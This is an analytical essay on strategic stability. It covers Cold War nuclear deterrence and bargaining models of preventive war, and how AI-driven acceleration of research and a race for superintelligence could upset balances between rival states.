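# Reaching stable arrangements for mass-destruction threats created by advanced AI

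## What it means for a weapons rivalry to be stable

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nine states now own them and several are bitter rivals. Strategists attribute much of this record to the rivalries being stable, at least most of the time, meaning that neither side expected to gain by attacking, even when alarms or accidents occurred. Advanced AI could upset this stability by helping states, and perhaps much smaller groups, make new means of mass destruction, and by weakening the threats of retaliation that have so far deterred the use of existing ones. Most of the ideas for judging whether such dangers can be stabilized come from the early nuclear age, when a fairly small circle of American analysts and officials had to develop them after the weapons were already in service.

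### Equilibrium, deterrence and the second strike

The word "stable" came into nuclear strategy from elementary physics. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection of essays from the US Army War College, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that he and his colleagues had borrowed the distinction between a stable equilibrium, which recovers from a disturbance, and an unstable one, which falls apart. A marble at the bottom of a bowl returns to its place after a nudge, while a marble balanced on an upturned bowl rolls off. In a rivalry between states, an arrangement is stable if no party gains by leaving it on its own and it survives small shocks. Two governments that both prefer peace still fail the second condition if a false radar reading could start a war between them.

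Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would bring too much harm in return or would probably fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as destroying the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's chance of success. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to parking a car under a camera with nothing on the back seat, so that a thief will probably try another car. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, distinguishes the two by target, with denial aimed at the aggressor's armed forces and punishment at things its civilians value. But denial need not involve hitting anything. Quick detection of disease outbreaks and a quick medical response would make a biological attack less worth launching, and Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, counts this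 among the few defences that seem purely stabilising. Punishment works only on an attacker whom the victim can identify and hurt, whereas denial requires neither.

A further weakness of nuclear punishment is that an attacker can destroy the bombs on the ground before they are used. Deterrence therefore requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, made this point against the common opinion of the day. A journalist had written that only a madman would attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958) replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that even if those bombers stood at ten separate places in very strong shelters, the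 chance of any one of them surviving such an attack would be about one in a million.

Survival is also only one of the hurdles Wohlstetter listed. A retaliatory force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Losses compound from one wartime hurdle to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 bombers has an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles. About 33 would complete the mission. If only the chance of surviving the first blow changed, falling to 10 per cent, about four would. This is why an attacker would aim at the weapons first, which strategists call counterforce, and why comparing the two sides' warhead counts is not much help in judging who deters whom.

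### Reasons to strike first and reasons to build

Crisis stability exists when neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis. NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives an example from before the nuclear age. In 1941 the United States sent its best bombers to the Philippines to give Japan pause, and parked them wing tip to wing tip so that they could take off quickly. This made them an excellent target, and Japan attacked them. The bombers made the first blow more rewarding once war was near, but they did not cause the war. The historian Francis Gavin points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that American demands on Japan had already made war very likely, and that both governments knew it.

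The danger grows when both sides' weapons are vulnerable to a first strike. Suppose that a country would suffer 100 units of damage in a war if its rival struck first, 40 if it struck first itself, and none if peace held. Waiting is then the better choice only while the country puts the chance of an imminent attack below 40 per cent. If both sides protect their weapons, so that even a successful first strike brings heavy retaliation and 95 units of damage, the country can wait until it is 95 per cent sure. The rival faces the same choice, so when weapons are vulnerable, each side knows that the other may strike out of fear, and this makes it more afraid. Schelling built much of his theory on this loop. In Colby and Gerson, the nuclear policy analyst James Acton limits the term "crisis stability" to the fear that the other side is about to strike first. He adds that a frightened government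 might well fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down, and thinks this more likely than an all-out attempt to disarm it.

Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a reason to rush new weapons into its forces. Missile defence can undermine it. A modest defence could not stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles left after a first strike, so the side facing it has a reason to build more missiles quickly. Chyba says China, whose intercontinental force was small when he wrote, would probably see American defences this way, even though the same defences might usefully deter North Korea. How a state bases a weapon matters as much as the weapon's design. A missile with many warheads tempts an enemy to shoot first if it sits in a silo that one or two warheads can destroy, but much less if it is in a submarine that nobody can find.

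Schelling called a weapon "good" if it could only hurt people and could not threaten the other side's retaliatory force, and "bad" if it gave an advantage to whoever fired first. This classification still sounds perverse, since it implies that a rivalry is safest when each side's cities are exposed to attack but its weapons are protected.

### How the nuclear balance formed

For a long time, no one in government saw things that way. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson that two books published in 1946 already contained the main ideas. Bernard Brodie argued that the bomb threatened cities above all and that the ability to retaliate would prevent war. William Borden expected a war between air forces that would begin with each side trying to destroy the other's bombs.

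For some years Borden's picture was closer to the facts. The United States had a huge lead, with 428 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 25 in 1951 and 1,169 to 120 in 1953, but its officials still felt insecure. Wohlstetter's team at RAND found that they had good reason to. In a crisis, Strategic Air Command's nuclear bombers would fly to overseas bases, many within Soviet reach, and stand close together beside the fuel tanks while they refuelled and loaded their bombs. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each, as many as the Soviet Union had in 1953, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers sent to those bases. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, an internal paper of 1954, called a vulnerable bomber force "an urgent invitation".

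Protecting the bombers would take years and a great deal of money, so in the meantime President Eisenhower intended to launch them on warning of a Soviet attack and destroy as much of the Soviet force as possible before it took off. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff brought him a study that went further, recommending that the United States consider deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union soon, before it grew stronger. He rejected it. Launching first on warning made retaliation more certain, but it also created crisis instability if Soviet leaders reasoned the same way. American analysts came to assume that they did, on little evidence. Gerson notes that the relevant Soviet archives are still closed.

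Planners also did not welcome the balance when they saw it coming. In February 1955 a scientific panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, forecast that by the mid-1960s each country would be able to destroy the other no matter who struck first. The panel called this a period of "instability" and urged the government to delay entering it for as long as possible, whereas later strategists would call the condition mutually assured destruction and treat it as the essence of stability. Diplomacy achieved little in these years. The Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let each side photograph the other's territory from the air, and a conference on surprise attack, held in Geneva at the end of 1958, broke up after five weeks without agreement.

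The position changed mostly because of engineering. *Navy Commemorates 50th Anniversary Of First SSBN Deterrent Patrol* (Early, 2010) records that the submarine USS *George Washington* left on the first American missile-submarine patrol on 15 November 1960, carrying 16 Polaris missiles. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, had argued that such a force would give leaders time to think, since they would no longer have to fire to avoid losing their weapons. The Air Force spread its new Minuteman missiles among hardened underground silos, and the government retired older types that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile needed to arrive. When senators asked Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, why he was glad that the Soviet Union was protecting its own weapons too, he answered that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they felt exposed to attack themselves.

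The Cuban missile crisis came in the middle of this change. It lasted from 16 to 28 October 1962, after American reconnaissance photographs had shown Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba (Sherwin, *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*). Neither leader had ordered or knew about some of the worst moments. The National Security Archive takes the recollections of Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on the Soviet submarine B-59, as implicit confirmation that on the night of 27 October its captain could have used a nuclear torpedo against the American forces hunting it. Whether the captain ordered the torpedo prepared is less certain, and the Archive calls the account in which he did controversial. On 31 October, with the crisis supposedly over, the US Navy forced another Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it also carried a nuclear torpedo, according to Burr and Blanton (2002), *U.S. and Soviet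 Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

In their *Introduction* to a group of essays on new military technology, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) recount how a bear intruding at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signaling that war had begun. An officer caught the mistake before interceptors with nuclear weapons took off.

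Historians at the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office judge that the Soviet build-up had ended American superiority by May 1972. That month, nearly 27 years after Hiroshima, the two governments signed a treaty restricting missile defences and an agreement capping long-range missiles, both summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

How much the balance of forces contributed to stability is open to dispute. Gavin observes that the superpowers reached their most important understanding, over Germany and Berlin, in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead, and that relations worsened after 1972. Both sides also kept to the new limits on numbers of weapons while spending heavily on accuracy, stealth and speed. Strategists never agreed on how hard stability was to reach. Wohlstetter thought the balance was delicate, while others held that almost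 nothing could upset it once both sides had a few weapons likely to survive an attack. If they were right, many new technologies can appear without doing much harm to stability. The 1950s give more support to Wohlstetter, because the American force was vulnerable for years while most commentators believed that deterrence was automatic. The absence of war in that period is weak evidence for either view, because so much depended on individual officers.

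### What advanced AI could change

AI is an enabling technology that can speed up or improve many weapons at once. Chyba considers how it could threaten the nuclear missiles that Russia and China keep on trucks so that an attacker cannot know where to aim. Large numbers of satellites could watch the roads almost continuously while AI sifted the images, and very fast missiles could then strike a truck before it moved on. Interference with command networks would make matters worse. Decoys, tunnels and jamming might defeat such a system, but a government that feared it could still decide to launch its missiles on warning, as Eisenhower had. That would bring back the old danger even if no one had built a better bomb.

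The speed of technical change is a separate problem. Even in the 1950s, expert analysis fell behind. Wohlstetter cites the physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate, who in 1956 thought it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Within two years, everyone knew that these missiles would carry hydrogen bombs, and Blackett's calculations about the balance were worthless. AI systems that carry out research could shorten the interval between such surprises. Chyba also asks whether a technology may advance faster than states can negotiate rules for it, and whether a rival can see the advance at all. Missile defences need visible tests, but progress in AI or cyber weapons can stay secret until someone uses the technology, which pushes governments towards assuming the worst.

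The number of actors may also grow. The theory of stability was developed for a rivalry between two superpowers, and Trinkunas and Lin argue that the spread of new technologies to more states undermines its assumptions. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used drones and other new systems to nearly neutralise Russia's Black Sea fleet. Trinkunas and Lin think technology could also help stability, for example through better warning, safer communications and ways to fool an attacker's sensors, but they and their fellow contributors are pessimistic about the short and medium term.

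The rivalry involves several classes of weapon. Nuclear weapons come first because they can already destroy whole societies and the existing balance depends on them. Biological weapons spread disease, and as biotechnology gets cheaper, more people can get the means to make them. Cyber weapons are programs that spy on, disable or damage an opponent's computers and whatever those computers control, which may include power grids or nuclear command. Autonomous drones find and attack targets without a human operator, so a small force could strike on a scale that once needed an army. New kinds of weapon may also be invented, and no one can prepare a specific defence against them. These classes interact. For example, Chyba notes that American nuclear policy under both Obama and Trump left open the possibility of a nuclear response to very lethal biological weapons.

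There is also a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fear is that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

The Cold War also had a series of shocks, including the Soviet atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile. They came years apart, and hiding or sheltering the retaliatory force was a remedy for most of them. Even so, the first Polaris submarine patrol came eleven years after the first Soviet atomic test. Hidden submarines don't help against an engineered disease of unknown origin, so several AI-driven shocks might each need a different remedy, and need it sooner. The central question is whether a new balance will form after each shock before the next one arrives.

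## Finding out whether a stable arrangement exists

When a new weapon or a leap in AI upsets a balance, the remedy depends on whether a new balance is possible. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes two dangers in a period when AI automates scientific research and technology changes much faster than before. The first is fundamental instability, in which no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in keeping. The second is failure to navigate, in which such an arrangement exists but leaders do not reach it.

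A situation may be fundamentally unstable because a technology makes second strikes impossible, or because one country will soon outmatch the rest of the world and cannot convincingly promise not to disempower everyone else. Leaders may also fail to reach a stable arrangement even when one exists. They might misjudge their position and hold out for better terms than they can get, or the only workable arrangement might be so unfamiliar that nobody identifies it or learns to trust it in time. A ruler might also expect to gain personally from a war that would be terrible for the country.

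In a fundamentally unstable situation, there is no stable arrangement for diplomacy to find, so someone has to change the facts, for instance by making weapons harder to destroy, slowing the shift in power, or creating a way to enforce promises. The vulnerability of American bombers in the 1950s was such a problem, and submarines did far more to solve it than the Geneva conference did. If a workable arrangement exists but leaders have not found it, they need analysis, communication and early agreement on terms, and new hardware may only make them more suspicious. Cotton-Barratt thinks this second danger, which he calls failure to navigate, is probably easier to reduce. He suggests spreading a shared understanding of the strategic situation and agreeing early to share the power that AI brings as well as the wealth, since many people and institutions want power for its own sake.

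### Why states fight when war costs both of them

Cotton-Barratt's analysis rests on the work of the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon examined why rational states fight when a settlement could leave both better off. Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 100, that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can then expect 50 from a war and B can expect 30, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. To explain a war between rational governments, one therefore has to show what kept them from agreeing on such a division, not just that each hoped to gain from fighting.

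Fearon found three possible answers, one of which is private information. Governments know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, many Russian leaders thought little of Japan's military. Announcing that their forces were good would not have helped the Japanese, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and revealing their plans would have made winning harder. AI makes this problem worse. As the undated essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, satellite images give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity, but not of the algorithms run there or of what the resulting AI can do.

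Another answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it once it is stronger. The last answer is that the disputed thing, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon found this less convincing, since states can usually compensate each other in some other way. The political scientist Robert Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which argues that indivisibility is also a commitment problem. If one side would win an indivisible prize 60 per cent of the time, both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds than to fight, but they don't because the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

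Cotton-Barratt treats all of Fearon's rational causes as forms of fundamental instability, and irrational decisions as failures to navigate. Private information, one of these causes, doesn't fit this scheme well, because two states that misjudge each other's strength may well have an arrangement available that both would keep, and inspections might help them find it. For choosing a remedy, it seems better to treat private information as an obstacle to navigation and reserve "fundamental instability" for commitment problems that nobody can solve.

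An advantage in striking first can create a commitment problem by itself. Suppose that A has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first but only 45 per cent if B does, and that each side still loses 10 by fighting. A then needs at least 65 of the 100 to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 45, which is together more than 100, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held exaggerated views about the advantage of attacking, they did not reason this way. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of possible deals, so that other causes of war have more effect.

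### When power shifts too fast to buy peace

Fearon judged preventive motives, where a state attacks now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, to be more common and more important than the fear of being struck first. In his account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The usual explanation is that it expects the rival to attack once it is strong enough.

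Powell showed that the same mechanism can explain preventive wars, first-strike advantages, and disputes over territory that is itself a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights. Two sides are dividing a benefit that renews every period, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can fight now to secure an expected share, but fighting destroys part of the total. The side that is weak today but growing stronger must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting now. If that amount is large, some of it must come in later periods. But once the growing side is strong, it will give up no more than it has to, and the rival foresees this and ignores any promise of more than that. If the credible part of the offer is worth less than a war, the rival attacks before the other side grows strong. In Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power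 from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what it could secure by force.

A worked example can show how large a shift is too large. It adapts Fearon's version of the model, in which the rising side makes the offers. Let the stake be worth 1 per period, and let both sides value next period's benefits at a fraction *d* of this period's. War lowers the declining side's payoff by *c* in every period from then on, because the damage lasts a long time. Its chance of winning is *p* if it fights now and *q* if it fights in any later period.

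If the declining side attacks now, it expects *p* − *c* in every period, which adds up to

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

If it waits, the most it can receive in this period is the whole stake. From the next period on, the rising side will offer only just enough to avert a war, which is *q* − *c* per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*(*q* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

The declining side attacks if a war now is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives the condition

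*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

The derivation assumes that the rising side can offer at most the whole stake in any period, and that *q* is at least *c*, so that the declining side would still fight if it were offered nothing. It also assumes that both sides know all these numbers, so the war that follows does not result from a misunderstanding.

If *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The left side of the condition is then 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, which exceeds the threshold, so the declining side attacks. To prevent this, the rising side would have to hand over 1.2 times the stake in the first period, which is impossible. If the chance falls only to 0.45, the left side is 0.095, and handing over three quarters of the stake is enough to prevent an attack.

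A fast shift in power can cause a war that a slower shift of the same size would not. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.2. If it falls in one step, the left side of the inequality is 0.42 and there is a war. If it falls in eight steps of 0.05, the left side never exceeds 0.105, and the rising side can prevent war every time by conceding enough of the stake. It concedes 85 per cent in the first period, 80 per cent in the next, and so on down to 50 per cent. After that it concedes nothing, because the other side no longer gains by fighting. The small steps help only because they take eight periods. If all eight came within one of the original periods, with *d* adjusted to the shorter intervals, the first step would cause a war.

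These thresholds depend on who makes the offers. In Powell's version of the preventive-war model, the declining side makes them. If war also reduces the rising side's payoff by 0.2 per period, the threshold in the example rises from 0.12 to 0.48, and the fall from 0.5 to 0.4 no longer causes a war. Real negotiations lie somewhere in between, so 0.12 should not be used as an estimate.

If *c* is larger than *p*, an attack is worth less than nothing, so the declining side does better to give up the entire stake. This is normally true of nuclear war. Attacking can become rational again only if the declining side fears something worse than losing the stake, such as subjugation or extermination. Suppose that *p* is 0.5, that war costs three times the stake, and that the declining side is certain to suffer this fate next period if it waits, or at once if it fights and loses. An attack would then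 make sense only if the fate were more than 6.5 times as bad as the stake is good. People who expect superintelligence to bring permanent domination may believe they face a loss this large.

The rising side can also avert a war by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that it may have good reason to transfer or restrict the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. This possibility is also an objection to the theory, because two sides that want to avoid a war over a shift in power have a strong reason to bargain over the shift itself. Anyone who predicts preventive war therefore has to explain why they can't. With AI, a plausible explanation is that a state could agree to restrain its research and then continue it in secret.

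### The American monopoly as a test

President Truman's government did not attack the Soviet Union during the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, although war might have been expected because American officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb too. Some Americans wanted to act before then. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat.

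The model can account for that decision. The American stockpile was small, and in May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon judged that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, so *p* was lower than one might expect from a monopoly. The cost *c* was high, because the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first bomb in 1953, so the decline seemed further off than it was.

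But this is an explanation after the fact, and someone could have picked different values to explain a war. The model also leaves out that many Americans thought a surprise attack would be wrong. The case is good evidence that a monopoly can end without a war even when everyone sees the end coming, but it provides little evidence about where the threshold lies.

The temptation to wage preventive war outlasted the American nuclear monopoly. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work, but was troubled by the expense. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, in which a state attacks because one war looks cheaper than staying armed. Eisenhower nevertheless rejected preventive war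 in 1954.

Germany in 1914 fits the theory better. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon concludes that this preventive motive made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but probably did not cause the war by itself.

### Preventive attacks on AI projects

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. They set out variables that increase or reduce the pressure for a preventive attack, and use them to analyse three scenarios. Leaders' beliefs strongly affect this pressure. In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) concludes that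 the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how much AI could change may also make an attack more tempting.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. One possible reason for the difference, based on the bargaining model, is that a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, and AGI may have improved its chances in a war. A state that wants to stop a rival's project has to act on a forecast, and may only delay the project. However, the United States did not attack to preserve its nuclear monopoly, the only one in history.

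Researchers disagree about how large a power shift to expect. Fearon himself argues, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. If he is right, getting AGI first would not bring a sudden military advantage large enough to justify an attack on a rival's project. In the model's terms, the gap between *p* and *q* would be small and *c* would be enormous. By contrast, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a country that develops superintelligence alone will more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could punish it for breaking its earlier promises. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power.

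Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not agree with him. In the same collection, the strategist Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe and expect. A government that wrongly thought its rival was close to being able to disarm it could still attack.

The attack might also be much smaller than the war in the model. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, at far less cost to itself than an invasion. But a government that considers only the cost of the first strike will underestimate *c*, because the victim chooses the response. Between nuclear powers, the expected cost has to include the chance of escalation.

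The calculation also changes as AGI spreads. An agreement that the United States and China would both keep while neither has AGI may stop suiting one of them once it is ahead. CNAS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, is useful here because it examines the choices facing American and Chinese leaders in successive phases, from neither state having AGI to both having it.

### When more than one outcome is stable

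Sometimes a good arrangement and a bad one can both sustain themselves. In the earlier example of two vulnerable nuclear forces, both sides wait if they both expect peace, and both try to strike first if they both expect an attack. Either way, their expectations prove correct. The weapons are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what each side expects, including what it thinks the other expects of it.

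Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would end up fighting if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. This is a fair objection to Schelling's loop of mutual fear. But talking may help less if leaders have only minutes to decide, or if each side suspects the other of using the talks to gain time. With a new technology, the two sides also have no history of peaceful behaviour from which to learn what to expect.

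In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals for a period of very fast technological growth, Lukas Finnveden argues that there is reason to propose norms early. He worries about brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising the risk of a disaster to make the other side back down. President Kennedy put the risk of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. New weapons would arrive without norms for their use, and AI might also provide new ways to make threats binding. A leader could program an AI system to carry out a threat and then hand control to it, or use accurate lie detection to prove that the threat was sincere.

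Finnveden sums up the main advice of traditional game theory as committing to something crazy before the opponent does, so that giving in becomes the opponent's best choice. If both sides do this at about the same time, both have to carry out their threats. Finnveden instead proposes suggesting a way to handle the situation before it arises. Once people expect each other to follow the suggestion, following it may become the rational choice, even though nobody enforces it.

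He gives three tests for such a norm. It should make for a good society if everyone follows it, it should be worth following if everyone else does, and it should not fail badly if people settle on slightly different versions. One of his candidates is that no country or company may start an intelligence explosion, rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI itself, unless someone else has already started one or most other nations agree. This would probably pass the first test. The first exception makes it weak on the other two, because a false report that someone had started would release everyone else from the norm. Requiring confirmation of the report would make the norm more robust, but would also give a real violator a head start.

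Norms of this kind help parties choose among arrangements they would be willing to keep, but they cannot keep a party in an arrangement it would gain by leaving.

### A diagnostic checklist

For a particular rivalry, it makes sense to ask these questions roughly in order:

1. Can anyone name a settlement that every party would prefer to war at the present balance of power? If not, check first whether the parties disagree about who would win, because a costly war nearly always leaves room for some deal.
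2. Would a party gain by striking first even if it were sure that the others wanted peace? If so, protecting the vulnerable weapons is more urgent than negotiating.
3. How far will the balance shift before the parties can respond, and can the rising side compensate the declining side in time? If it cannot, the options are to slow the shift, to share the new strength, or to find a way to enforce promises.
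4. What does the declining side believe will happen to it if it waits? Fear of destruction or permanent subjugation can make even a ruinous war look acceptable, so the rising side has to address that fear whether or not it is justified.
5. Do the parties know enough about each other's capabilities to bargain? Inspections can help, but they can also cause alarm if they reveal a large lead.
6. Will the people who decide on war bear its costs? A deal that is good for a country may not restrain a ruler who expects to profit from fighting.
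7. If several arrangements would hold, which one does each party expect the others to follow? If the answer is unclear, someone should propose one publicly before a crisis begins.

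## Comparing the speed of new weapons with the speed of adjustment

Even when a stable arrangement exists, rivals need time to reach it. Armed forces have to protect or replace weapons, planners have to rethink doctrine, and diplomats have to agree on rules. Rivals who would settle after one new weapon may never settle if others keep arriving before they finish adjusting. A simple model of arms races shows when new weapons arrive too fast for rivals to settle.

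### Richardson's arms-race model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who also pioneered the statistical study of war, described an arms race with a pair of equations. Each side arms faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more it already has itself, because weapons are expensive to keep. A constant grievance also makes it arm whatever the rival does. If the two sides have *x* and *y* units of arms and behave alike, then

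rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, *a* is how much the cost of its own arms restrains it, and *g* is the grievance.

If *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.3 per year, and *g* is 1 unit per year, each side's arsenal settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*), or 5 units. If neither side reacted to the other, each would stop at 2 units, so 3 of each side's 5 units exist only because the rival is armed too.

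Now suppose that a new weapon leads both sides to add one unit at once. The excess over 5 shrinks at a rate of *a* − *k*, or 0.2 per year, so it falls to about 37 per cent of its original size in 5 years (the time constant). After 2 years 67 per cent of the shock remains, and after 15 years 5 per cent. Shocks that come 15 years apart therefore hardly overlap. If they come every 2 years, the remainders add up to 0.67 + 0.67² + 0.67³ and so on, which is about 2. After many shocks, each side therefore still has about two shocks' worth of extra arms when the next one arrives, and about three just afterwards. The excess no longer grows from one shock to the next, but arms never return to their resting level.

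If each side reacts twice as strongly, so that *k* is 0.6, the race does not settle. Any excess grows by about 10 per cent a year and doubles in seven years, even without further shocks. The two sides still stay roughly equal, because a gap between them closes at a rate of *a* + *k*, so equality between rivals does not prove that a race is under control. When the sides have different values of *a* and *k*, the race settles only if the product of the two *a* values exceeds the product of the two *k* values, so one calm government can steady a rivalry with an anxious one.

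Suppose a general speed-up of research makes shocks in the model come every 18 months instead of every 15 years. If the two sides adjust no faster than before, the excess that remains when the next shock arrives rises from 5 per cent of a shock to nearly three shocks. If *k* and *a* also rise tenfold, the excess stays at 5 per cent and the same events happen ten times faster.

These equations leave out a good deal. They treat arms as a single quantity, so a new weapon can add to the stock but cannot make old weapons useless. In the equations, governments see each other's arms and respond immediately, but real governments guess at secret programmes and may respond years later. The equations also keep *k* fixed, although a shock could frighten governments into reacting more strongly, and trade or treaties could calm them. They do not predict war either, and Richardson himself found that historians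 mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some. A single shock could also start a war before arms levels begin to settle, if it shifts power as suddenly as in Powell's bargaining model.

### How fast AI is speeding up research

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the most detailed case for a large acceleration. In it, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency with which AI systems use it grows tenfold. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, which they expect within two decades, total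 effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

Doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments take time and laboratories need equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort grows only fivefold a year once AI has caught up with people, which still comes to about ten-million-fold in a decade.

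However large this margin looks, it doesn't help with steps that extra thinking cannot shorten, such as waiting for the results of a drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation can make up for slower fields. Their reply is reasonable for technology as a whole but weaker for a military balance, which depends on particular weapons and defences. AI can speed up the search for software flaws much more than it can speed up shipbuilding. An attack that consists mostly of ideas and code could arrive quickly, while a defence that requires heavy construction or a vaccine tested in people would arrive slowly. The same delays would hold back an attacker who has to build and test something large.

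In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to a Chinese report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic had Claude rate how far AI had automated about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. In February Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work. By August it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent, but it did none of the work entirely alone.

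The rise in six months is striking, but AI's share of the work does not measure how much faster research goes. If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or lower, if people have to check everything it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, describes human review of code as the new bottleneck.

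AI systems have done worse when researchers asked them to come up with the central idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had not seen. In the human method, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the best achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes another test, which gave AI agents 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine-learning research problems. All five models fell short of the target.

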